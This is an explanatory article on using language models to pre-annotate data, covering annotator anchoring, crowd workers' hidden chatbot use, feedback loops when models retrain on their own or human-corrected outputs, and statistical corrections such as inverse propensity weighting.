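For two decades, a common way to get labels in bulk was to pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an early marketplace for such work, opened in 2005. Because individuals make mistakes, researchers often give each item to several people and keep the majority's label. At five labels per item, 10,000 items require 50,000 paid judgements.

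Language models match or outperform crowd workers on many fairly objective tasks, such as picking out names in a text, according to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026). A team can therefore have a model label everything and pay people only to check its work, an approach known as pre-annotation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that this can reduce weeks of labelling to days. It can also cost less than manual labelling and be more accurate than a model alone, but they found little research on how it affects label quality.

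Annotators save time when they review a model's suggestions instead of working out each label from scratch. But seeing a suggestion first can anchor their judgment, so they may accept a doubtful label that they would not have chosen on their own.

### Themes in community conversations

Anchoring is hardest to detect when several answers are plausible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied such a task with 410 annotators, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

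A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's choices as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with a second dataset of conversations from Boston.

The suggestions did not speed up the work. People without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain part of the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

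Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose labels much closer to the model's. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The theme "Basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, went from 4 excerpts to 19. Someone using the assisted labels to study vaccine decisions would think this motive was almost five times as common as someone using the unassisted labels would.

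The model's test scores rose too. Schroeder and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the ground truth, and recall is the share of the ground-truth labels that the model found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the score runs from 0 to 1. As an invented example, imagine that annotators working alone find a theme in 10 excerpts, and a model finds it in 20, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.53. If annotators who see the suggestions accept six more of them, they now mark 16 excerpts, 14 of which match the model's. F1 rises to 0.78, although the model's answers are the same.

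In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest increase was on a theme about health education, from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on labels it has influenced is bad practice, but expect it to become common as more teams rely on people to approve a model's output.

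### The same score from better or worse labels

A higher agreement score does not show whether the labels got better. Suppose a model agrees with independent labels on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items. If reviewers accept its answer on half of the other 40, measured agreement rises to 80, although the model is unchanged. At that same score, the dataset has gained ten correct labels overall if the model was right on 15 of the 20 changed answers, and lost ten if it was right on only five.

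Such labels also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model agrees with the independent labels on 70 of the 100 items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It matched the old labels on 14 of the 20 changed items, so it matches the new labels on only six of them, and its score falls from 70 to 62. The first model's score rises from 60 to 80, which puts it 18 points ahead.

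The New York excerpts have no answer key, so Schroeder and colleagues could not tell whether the suggestions corrected people or misled them. Even without suggestions, agreement among annotators was only low or moderate, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been oversights by the annotators. But GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched people's. The two models may share a way of labelling some themes that differs from people's. If so, a majority vote among assisted annotators measures something different from what the researchers intended.

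### Emissions figures with a correct answer

Beck and colleagues chose a task with known answers. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three suggestions each participant saw were either all correct or all wrong. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of which were wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results.

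How often people caught an error depended on what kind it was:

| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

The first two can be found by comparing the suggestion with the table, but the third requires understanding the rules. One correct suggestion also depended on specialist knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

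The reviewers' overall accuracy was about 67%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, so they improved a poor set of suggestions but left many errors. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% figure may reflect confusion about the rules more than anchoring.

The accuracy of the first three suggestions did not affect how people treated the other seven. Beck and colleagues think participants may have judged each table on its own, or may have already had firm opinions about AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either.

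Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both wrong and correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The paper's abstract presents the lower rejection rate as a harm because more errors got through.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Suspicion improved accuracy in this test because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who rejected an extra tenth of both the wrong and the correct suggestions would gain here, but would do much more harm than good on a batch where 95 of 100 suggestions were right.

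### When suggestions help

Suggestions seem most useful for things that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what short texts in several languages revealed about the speaker. When they worked through more than 10,000 items, the labels they applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but recall was often only about 0.5. For example, they missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian speaker, which a language model identified. These figures come from items where people and the model disagreed, so they exaggerate how much people miss in general.

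To prevent anchoring, *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's answer only after they had given their own. This produces an independent label for every item, but it loses most of the labour saving because people still do all the original work. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) describes a less laborious approach: checking a model against human labels and having people redo the ones it got wrong, which improved accuracy in one earlier study. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or several alternative labels, but they did not test either.

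### Agreement without independence

Researchers commonly treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. This makes sense if the annotators work separately. If two people each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they both accept every suggestion from a model that is right 80% of the time, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

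In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted them. Beck and colleagues warn that several studies reporting good results from pre-annotation may have overestimated quality because they measured it by agreement.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a way to check yes-or-no labels when reviewers may share a bias, such as a preference for the longer of two answers. The method does not track only the probability that a label is correct. It keeps a separate probability for each combination of a correct or wrong label with an active or inactive bias. The following invented numbers, which fit their formula, give the chance that a reviewer approves a label:

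| | No shared bias | Shared bias in favour of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 80% | 98% |
| Label is wrong | 20% | 80% |

In this example, the label is initially as likely to be wrong as right, and there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, ten reviews will typically produce eight approvals and two rejections. A method that ignores the bias multiplies the odds by four for each approval and divides them by four for each rejection, which gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong label.

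Under JABER, the probability that the label is correct would be only about 80%. Eight approvals out of ten are equally likely if the label is correct and the reviews are unbiased, or if the label is wrong and the reviews are biased, but the first case was four times as likely at the start. More reviews of the same kind cannot show which case is true. Yang and colleagues found something similar in one test, on a deliberately difficult set of comparisons between AI answers, where a language model's later judgements supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones.

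At each step, JABER chooses whether to accept the label, request another review, get a fresh label, send the item to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. It estimates the total cost of each option, including fees, the penalty for a wrong label and the choices that would remain, and picks the lowest. A fresh label can resolve the item if the bias affects the new labeller differently from the reviewers.

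Yang and colleagues tried JABER on 40 factual claims, with language models in every role. One claim said that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937, when in fact it did. The initial label, "refuted", was correct, but a background text gave the date as 22 September, and both the reviewer and the new labeller followed it. By then JABER gave the wrong label a 76% chance of being correct, but it sent the claim to an arbiter that had not seen the text. The arbiter found independent evidence and restored the right label.

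JABER got all 40 final labels right, only one more than a version that ignored shared bias. A version that followed a fixed order of checks did just as well at the same cost. JABER also needs advance estimates of how reliable each kind of check is and how strongly each bias affects it. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's total cost was 19% higher than that of a simpler version that tracked correctness and bias separately.

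### Workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can also get a model's suggestions when the researcher never intended them to. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in July and August 2025 with a short survey that included open-ended questions. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 84% of 49 on MTurk. The flagged answers were more alike than the others in both wording and meaning. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants. Amazon closed MTurk on 30 September 2026, according to In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*.

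Surveys completed entirely by software seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. Prolific funded the study and built the tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because they have no access to the tool.

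Researchers often rely on weaker signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed language model use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor clue. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

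Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Someone who asks a chatbot which label to click pastes nothing into the form, so the copy-and-paste test would probably miss them. In Xu and Malkin's study, all the chatbots the researchers tried answered an easy multiple-choice question correctly, but only 67% of flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. This suggests that people may use chatbots less often when they only have to click an answer than when they have to write one. If annotators do consult the same few models, their labels will share errors without the researcher knowing. The control group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment came from Prolific and could have included such people. If it did, its labels would already lean towards the models', and the true effect of suggestions would be larger than the one measured.

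The problem also affects people whose ratings help to train chatbots. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), citing an investigation by 404 Media, reports that several contractors hired to review ChatGPT conversations lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. People who check the contractors' work are instructed not to use AI detection tools, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and to look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. If a contractor submits ChatGPT's ratings of its own answers, OpenAI receives the model's judgement as human feedback.

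## Models retrained on human corrections of their own outputs

The labelling experiments ended once people had accepted or corrected a model's suggestions. A company would normally train its next model on those answers, show people the new suggestions and repeat the process. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) develops a theory of where this leads and tests part of it with 1,408 people. Predictions are "performative" when they change what they predict, as when a model influences the decisions it is predicting.

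### A firm that cannot check the answers

Their main example is a healthcare company whose software suggests diagnoses to doctors. Every patient has a true diagnosis, but finding it may take several specialists, so the company treats whatever the doctors decide as correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The company deploys a model that suggests an answer for each case.
2. People see the suggestions and make their decisions.
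3. The company trains the next model to match those decisions as closely as possible.

Let *q* be the quality of a model's answers, measured against the truth. The company cannot observe *q*. Sühr and colleagues define a "collaborative characteristic function", Δ(*q*) = *q* + *d*, which gives the average quality of people's decisions when they work with that model. The number *d* is the change in quality that people make, and it is negative if they make the answers worse. They assume that training is perfect, so the next model is as good as the decisions it learned from and has quality Δ(*q*). The model after that has quality Δ(Δ(*q*)), and so on.

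They prove that quality never falls if *d* is never negative, and never rises if *d* is never positive. In both cases, it eventually reaches a fixed point. In practice, people might improve some models and worsen others. There can then be several fixed points, and the first model's quality determines which one the company reaches.

In an invented example, two firms start with models that are right half the time. If *q* is the share of cases a model gets right, people working with that model get 0.6 + 0.3*q* of cases right at the first firm and 0.9*q* at the second. For simplicity, assume that every change people make corrects a mistake at the first firm and introduces one at the second.

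| Round | First firm: model's quality | First firm: suggestions accepted | Second firm: model's quality | Second firm: suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 92.5% | 0.45 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 0.825 | 97.8% | 0.405 | 96.0% |
| 4 | 0.848 | 99.3% | 0.365 | 96.4% |

The first firm's models approach a quality of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The second firm's models lose a tenth of their quality with each retraining, and after ten retrainings they are right 17% of the time.

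Neither firm can tell from how often people agree with the model whether its models are getting worse. Agreement rises at both firms because each model copies what people did with the previous one, whether or not they were right. In the first two rounds, agreement is higher at the firm whose models are getting worse. Both firms' models would also get a perfect score on the standard test, which compares a new model with the decisions it learned from.

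Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe a similar problem in general terms. When people rely heavily on a model, its measured errors can shrink towards zero because the data increasingly contain its own predictions.

Checking 100 cases from the fourth round against the truth would show the difference, since the first firm's model would get about 85 right and the second's about 36. Sühr and colleagues suggest asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses, or following patients to see whether the original diagnosis was correct.

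### Packing a knapsack

To measure how people change suggestions, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, because people find it hard but a computer can solve it exactly. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. Their score was the value of the chosen items as a percentage of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random scores about 60%.

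The researchers recruited participants in Britain through Prolific, and each participant solved ten problems. The analysis covered 1,289 people and excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. One group of 117 saw no suggestions. Six other groups, of 64 to 194 people, saw suggestions from models that averaged 72%, 80%, 84%, 88%, 90% or 92%.

| Suggestions | Model's average score | People's average score |
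|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People given suggestions from the weakest model scored much higher than the model itself. They scored slightly lower than people who had no suggestions, but this difference was not statistically significant. Raising the model's score by 20 points raised people's scores by only about three.

The interface showed participants the value of both their own selection and the model's, so they could have submitted the better one, but many did not. As the models improved, participants followed their suggestions more often, but those who departed from a suggestion were also more likely to submit something worse.

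Higher pay made no detectable difference to scores. Everyone who averaged at least 70% received £2, and separate groups who saw no suggestions could earn an extra 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above that. These groups' average scores were all between 88.6% and 90%, and the group with the largest bonus scored lowest. Beck and colleagues' bonus for checking emissions figures had no effect either. Sühr and colleagues did not vary pay among people who saw suggestions, so their conclusion that incentives would not alter the loop assumes that pay affects these people no more than it affects people who see no suggestions.

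They join up the results for the six models and infer that repeated retraining would settle at a score of about 92%. A straight line between the results for the weakest and strongest models implies that a firm starting at 72% would reach 89% after one retraining and 92% after two. But people scored 90.9% without any model, so the firm would end up less than two points above unaided work.

The 92% figure is also uncertain. People improved on the strongest model by an estimated 0.5 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and they tested no model above 92%. When they instead counted how many problems people solved perfectly, they found no fixed point within the range tested.

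A larger problem is that Sühr and colleagues never retrained a model on people's decisions. To avoid repeated rounds of experiments, they trained all six models on perfect solutions instead. A model trained on people's decisions would probably make more of the mistakes that people make, which other people might be less likely to notice. Sühr and colleagues themselves think such models would probably follow a different path. Doctors also have no display that shows the value of a diagnosis, so they may find it harder to improve on a poor suggestion.

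### When people leave the output unchanged

Some of the data used to train later models are outputs that nobody has corrected. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) imagine a photo-tagging model trained on pictures from the internet. Some people tag their new photos by hand, and others post the model's tags. When the developer collects photos again to train the next version, the data contain both kinds of tags.

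The effect depends partly on how the model handles cases it can't distinguish. Suppose a dataset contains photos of female health workers who could be nurses or doctors, and two thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that always chooses the more likely label will label every such photo "nurse", which is the same kind of amplification that turned noisy labels into a strong bias in the faces experiment. If the model labels as many new photos as the dataset already contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the share unchanged but is less accurate.

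Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a condition on the training method. They choose a measure of bias, such as the share of people a model labels as female. A method meets the condition with error δ if, whatever labels it trains on, the resulting model's average bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. They call this "uniform faithfulness", though the 2022 preprint of *Data Feedback Loops* called it "consistent calibration".

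Now let each round add *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and let the developer retrain on everything collected so far. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The formula comes from balancing the two sources of labels. Suppose the excess bias in the dataset has settled at *B*. New human labels have no excess bias, while new model labels have at most *B* + δ, because the model adds up to δ to the bias in its data. At that maximum, the dataset stays at *B* if *B* = (*B* + δ) × *k*/(*m* + *k*), which gives *B* = δ*k*/*m*. The limit above is the model's excess bias, *B* + δ. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when the model supplies half of the new labels and 10 points when it supplies 80%.

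This protection depends on a continuing supply of labels that the model has not influenced. At the firm Sühr and colleagues describe, everyone sees the model's suggestion before deciding, which may anchor their decision, so *m* is effectively zero and the formula sets no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on three tasks. In the simplest, they trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 0.3 points with 50%. Overall accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the classifier had ten times as much data, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift towards dogs.

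Gender labels were much less stable. In pictures of selected activities associated with women in the dataset, such as cooking, 70% of the people had female labels. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. Most of the increase from 70% therefore came from the first training, before any feedback. The formula could not have ruled out this result, because the initial δ of 20 points was large enough to allow predictions to reach 100% female. For activities associated with men, predictions became more male.

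For the third task, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences from web pages, some of them toxic. They compared two ways of generating text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, while nucleus sampling chooses at random among likely words. With 80% model-written text in each round, the results were as follows:

| | Human text | Beam search, first to last round | Nucleus sampling, first to last round |
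|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Completions classified as toxic | 23% | 14.5% to 11.5% | 14.5% to 14.5% |

Repeated quotation marks were a common fault in the output, so the researchers used them to measure repetitiveness. Beam search output became much more repetitive, by more than the formula allows, because beam search does not meet the condition. The first models' output was less toxic than the human text, and feedback under beam search made it less toxic still, which shows that "bias amplification" need not be harmful.

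The researchers then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, until it closely fitted its training examples. This made its output behave more like samples from the data, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the output was less coherent, and the share of its text that the model had memorised rose from 11% to 25%.

All three experiments assume that people post whatever the model produces. People who correct mistakes, or post only the outputs they like, would change the data in ways these experiments do not measure.

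### Predictions that change what happens to patients

A suggested diagnosis can change what a doctor writes down without changing which disease the patient had. Other predictions change the outcome itself. For example, navigation apps filled the streets of Leonia with traffic.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined an early and extreme medical version of this feedback loop. A model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will die, and doctors who trust it might give only palliative care. If the patient then dies, the record makes the prediction look correct. The paper simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death before the model's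 next update.

When clinicians trusted the model completely, its rate of false alarms kept rising as it was updated on these records, and it did worse than a model that had not been updated since 1997. Without feedback, the updated model did better. The effect was much smaller when clinicians were sceptical of the model. Updating only on the newest patients made the effect worse, because the training data no longer included the original, uncorrupted records that had limited it.

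The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not show the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. If every patient's predicted risk rises while the order stays the same, the AUC does not change, but more survivors cross the alarm threshold. Adam and colleagues returned to the subject in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022).

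Hospital warnings usually aim to prevent the outcome they predict, so a model retrained on the results can underestimate the risk. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model gives an alert when it estimates the risk at more than 30%, and alerts prevent half of these cases. The first model estimates 40% and gives alerts, so only 20 patients deteriorate. A new model trained on those patients estimates the risk at 20% and gives no alerts. Forty patients then deteriorate, the next model estimates 40%, and the alerts return. The estimates never settle, and in every second round 20 patients deteriorate because there were no alerts.

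One model can also damage the data used to train another. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, summarises a simulation study from Mount Sinai. If a model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. A hospital that later builds a model to predict death will then train it on records in which the usual link between symptoms and death is weaker.

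In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. They then simulated retraining with different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. A rate of 10% was closest to what they had observed.

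A single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over repeated retrainings. The effect was much milder than the runaway errors of the 2020 simulation, partly because most alerts did not change the outcome. The researchers say that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the effect. That filter would also remove many ordinary false alarms, which are needed in the training data for a model to learn when not to give an alert.

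### Signals that survive retraining

In these examples, the loop gradually replaces information about the world with information about the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that the reverse can happen, even when the model's influence is strong. In Hardt's main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Actual watch time then depends on two things:

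watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time.

Quality is the "stable signal", a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. β measures how self-fulfilling a prediction is. Retraining replaces the old prediction with the watch time that prediction produced.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so the model's influence is much stronger. Video A has a quality of 6 and video B a quality of 4, but the first model wrongly predicts 2 for A and 8 for B. After one retraining, the predictions are 2.4 and 7.6. They continue to approach 6 and 4, and A's prediction overtakes B's after 14 retrainings. Each retraining shrinks the remaining error by a tenth, because quality contributes again every time.

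The first firm in the earlier example improves for the same reason. The 0.6 in its rule, 0.6 + 0.3*q*, does not depend on the model. The second firm's rule, 0.9*q*, has no such term, so the decline continues.

If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. Such penalties usually stop a model from fitting noise, as in the television recommender of 2008, but here the penalty controls the feedback. A penalty of strength λ divides each new prediction by 1 + λ, and the predictions settle if λ is greater than β − 1. With β at 2 and λ at 4, the two videos end up with predictions of 0.20 and 0.13. They no longer measure quality, but A still ranks first. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also preserves the order.

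This guarantee requires promotion to affect all videos equally. Hardt also analyses the case where β varies between videos, and there the order can be wrong permanently. If β is 0.5 for A but 0.9 for B, perhaps because B has a more tempting thumbnail, the predictions settle at 1.2 for A and 4 for B, so the platform ranks B above A, the better video, however often it retrains.

The proofs also require every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. Retraining cannot recover a signal about something people no longer encounter, such as the unvisited restaurants in the simulated cities. A signal can also be stable but wrong. If doctors consistently misdiagnose a disease whatever the software suggests, the models will converge on that misdiagnosis.

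Even when retraining reaches a fixed point, a different model might do better. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) gives a simple case in which retraining finds the best model if predictions shift only the average of the data, but settles on a worse one if they also change how widely the data vary.

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, also 2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion than Hardt about AI systems that learn from their users. In its model, users adapt their behaviour to the system, prompts only partly reveal what users want, and the developer retrains on the resulting data without deliberately trying alternatives. The users and the AI have the same objective, which should make success easier.

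Banihashem and colleagues identify two ways the process can fail. It can get stuck at a result worse than the best available one, which has some chance of happening in every version of their model. In some versions, the system can also end up worse than it was before any retraining. To illustrate the first failure, suppose a chatbot handles an unusual kind of request badly. Users stop making such requests, so the developer collects no data for teaching the next version to handle them. Hardt's proofs exclude this situation by assuming that the requests keep coming.

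Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mix of human text and their own output. If the model's output makes up 80% of each new training set, the difference between the model and the human text shrinks by a fifth each round, so 11% of it is left after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all the earlier data, the difference still disappears, but more slowly.

This calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, so that Taori and Hashimoto's δ is zero. Without that assumption, a steady supply of human labels may not keep a model close to the human data. In their gender experiment, people supplied a fifth or half of the new labels in every round, but the model still moved further from the human data because it exaggerated the patterns it learned.

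### Recommenders that learn from a language model

Language models now supply some of the data that train recommenders. One method uses a model to predict which of two unfamiliar products a customer would prefer, then adds the prediction to the training data as if the customer had chosen that product. Another uses a model to write a profile of each customer, including guesses about age or occupation. Some systems also use a language model to choose the recommendations.

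In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested one system of each kind on data about films, books and local businesses. They divided the later part of each dataset into five periods. In each period, simulated users accepted one recommendation for each choice that real users had made, and the system retrained on the result. In the main test, the simulated users accepted every recommendation, so any mistakes in the recommendations went into the data.

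The profiles were often wrong from the start. For the film data, which include users' real details, GPT-4o predicted the wrong occupation for 93% of users, the wrong age group for 74% and the wrong gender for 25%. It described many people as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. When the researchers repeated the request, the predicted age changed for 21% of users. Other language models also invented occupations.

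Retraining did not correct these errors or make them much worse. The share of film users whom the profiles described as male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8% over the five periods, and the error rate for occupation stayed above 93%. The systems that used invented choices or profiles recommended items that were more popular than those people had really chosen, and this gap generally grew. The system in which a language model chose the recommendations did not start with a larger gap, but 4% to 13% of its recommendations were for items not in the dataset.

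Two groups of film users moved apart in that system's internal representation, and the distance between their centres rose from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups had almost identical tastes in genre, so the separation did not seem to reflect what people liked. Some of the increase may come from the method. Park and colleagues defined the groups by users' positions in the final period and then traced them back, which would tend to make the groups look closer together at the beginning. But the same method showed little or no such separation in LightGCN, a conventional recommender, so it probably does not explain the whole effect.

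For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that received the most attention when the language model made its recommendations was one the system itself had added. Replacing half of the added items with things people had chosen lowered this share to between 45% and 65%. The fall is roughly what one would expect from halving the number of added items, so it does not show that the model gave extra weight to its own earlier suggestions.

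The real choices made a clearer difference to accuracy. Park and colleagues measured recall, the share of a person's later choices that the system recommended. On the film data, recall fell by up to 6% over the five periods when all the new data came from accepted recommendations. When half came from real choices, it rose by 24%. The errors and the bias towards popular items persisted but were generally weaker.

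## Attempts to break the loop: corrected data, user controls and law

Real choices improved accuracy in Park and colleagues' tests, but a working platform has no separate source of them, because its recommendations influence much of what people do there. It can instead correct its logged data to account for which items it showed, or let users override what it has learned about them. Laws in the EU and China also require platforms to give people some control over their recommendations.

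### Giving rare displays more weight

Inverse propensity weighting corrects a log for unequal exposure. The propensity is the probability that the system shows an item on a given visit, and the method divides each response by that probability. Take the person from the A and B example, who clicks either item half the time it appears. Over 100 visits, the ranker shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the log typically looks like this:

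| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of display | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Displays | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks | 45 | 5 |
| Clicks divided by probability | 50 | 50 |

A has nine times as many clicks as B, but the weighted totals are equal. Each total estimates how many clicks the item would have received if the system had shown it on all 100 visits.

Dividing clicks by displays would also give the two items equal scores here. The weights become useful when the probability of display varies with the person's circumstances. Suppose half of the 100 visits fall at weekends, when the system shows B with probability 0.9 and the person clicks it 80% of the time. On weekdays the probability is 0.1 and the person clicks B 20% of the time. B then gets 36 clicks from 45 weekend displays and one click from five weekday displays, or 74% of displays overall. Weighting gives 36/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 50 clicks per 100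 visits, which is the true average. A company training a model on such a log can multiply each error by the same weights, so that mistakes on rarely shown items count for more.

Very low probabilities make the estimates unreliable. If the ranker showed B with probability 0.01, the estimate after a single display would be 100 if the person clicked and 0 if not.

The method fails for items that have no chance of being shown, because there are no responses to divide. These corrections therefore depend on random exploration, in which the system picks some items by chance so that each has a known probability of appearing. Like independent labels used to test a model, the responses are useful because the model did not choose which items people judged. Weng and colleagues' method of moving quiet restaurants up the list also gives neglected items more exposure, but a fixed bonus does not guarantee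 every item a chance of being shown.

Exploration loses clicks whenever a random item is worse than the one it replaces. If someone clicks A half the time and B one time in five, moving ten displays from A to B loses three clicks on average. Most items in a large catalogue suit any one person badly. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) therefore reject recommending everything at random, although it would end the loop.

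Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing random titles would reduce Netflix engagement by 16%. If the loss is proportional, making 1% of displays random might reduce it by about 0.16%. But with about 7,000 titles, each would get only one random display in every 700,000 total displays. Across millions of viewers, that could be enough to estimate a title's general appeal, though it would provide almost no information about one person's interest in it.

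### A correction for repeated retraining

Standard weighting treats a log as a single batch, but a recommender that retrains produces a series of batches, each influenced by the last. In Krauth and colleagues' analysis, earlier responses affect the next recommendations only through the model's current estimates of what people like. The right weight therefore depends on the probability of a recommendation given those estimates. The platform can calculate this probability from its own system, without knowing anything else about the user.

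Many recommender systems never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the probability of showing them an item drops to zero after its first display. Krauth and colleagues' method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), handles this by reusing the person's response to that first display for later rounds, when the item could not appear.

Suppose the system makes one recommendation per round. Let *N* be the number of possible pairs of person and item, and *t* the number of recommendations so far. The response to recommendation number *s* gets the weight

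*N*/(*N* − *s*) × [(*t* − *s*) + (*N* − *t*)/(*N* − *s* + 1) × 1/*P*],

where *P* is the probability that the system gave that recommendation at the time. Take one person and four films, two of which the system has recommended. It picked the first at random, so *P* was 0.25 and the weight is 4. If it also picked the second at random from the remaining three, *P* was 1/3 and the weight is again 4. Now suppose the model had a favourite among those three and gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The second weight is then 1.7 if the system showed the favourite and 13.3 if it showed either of the others.

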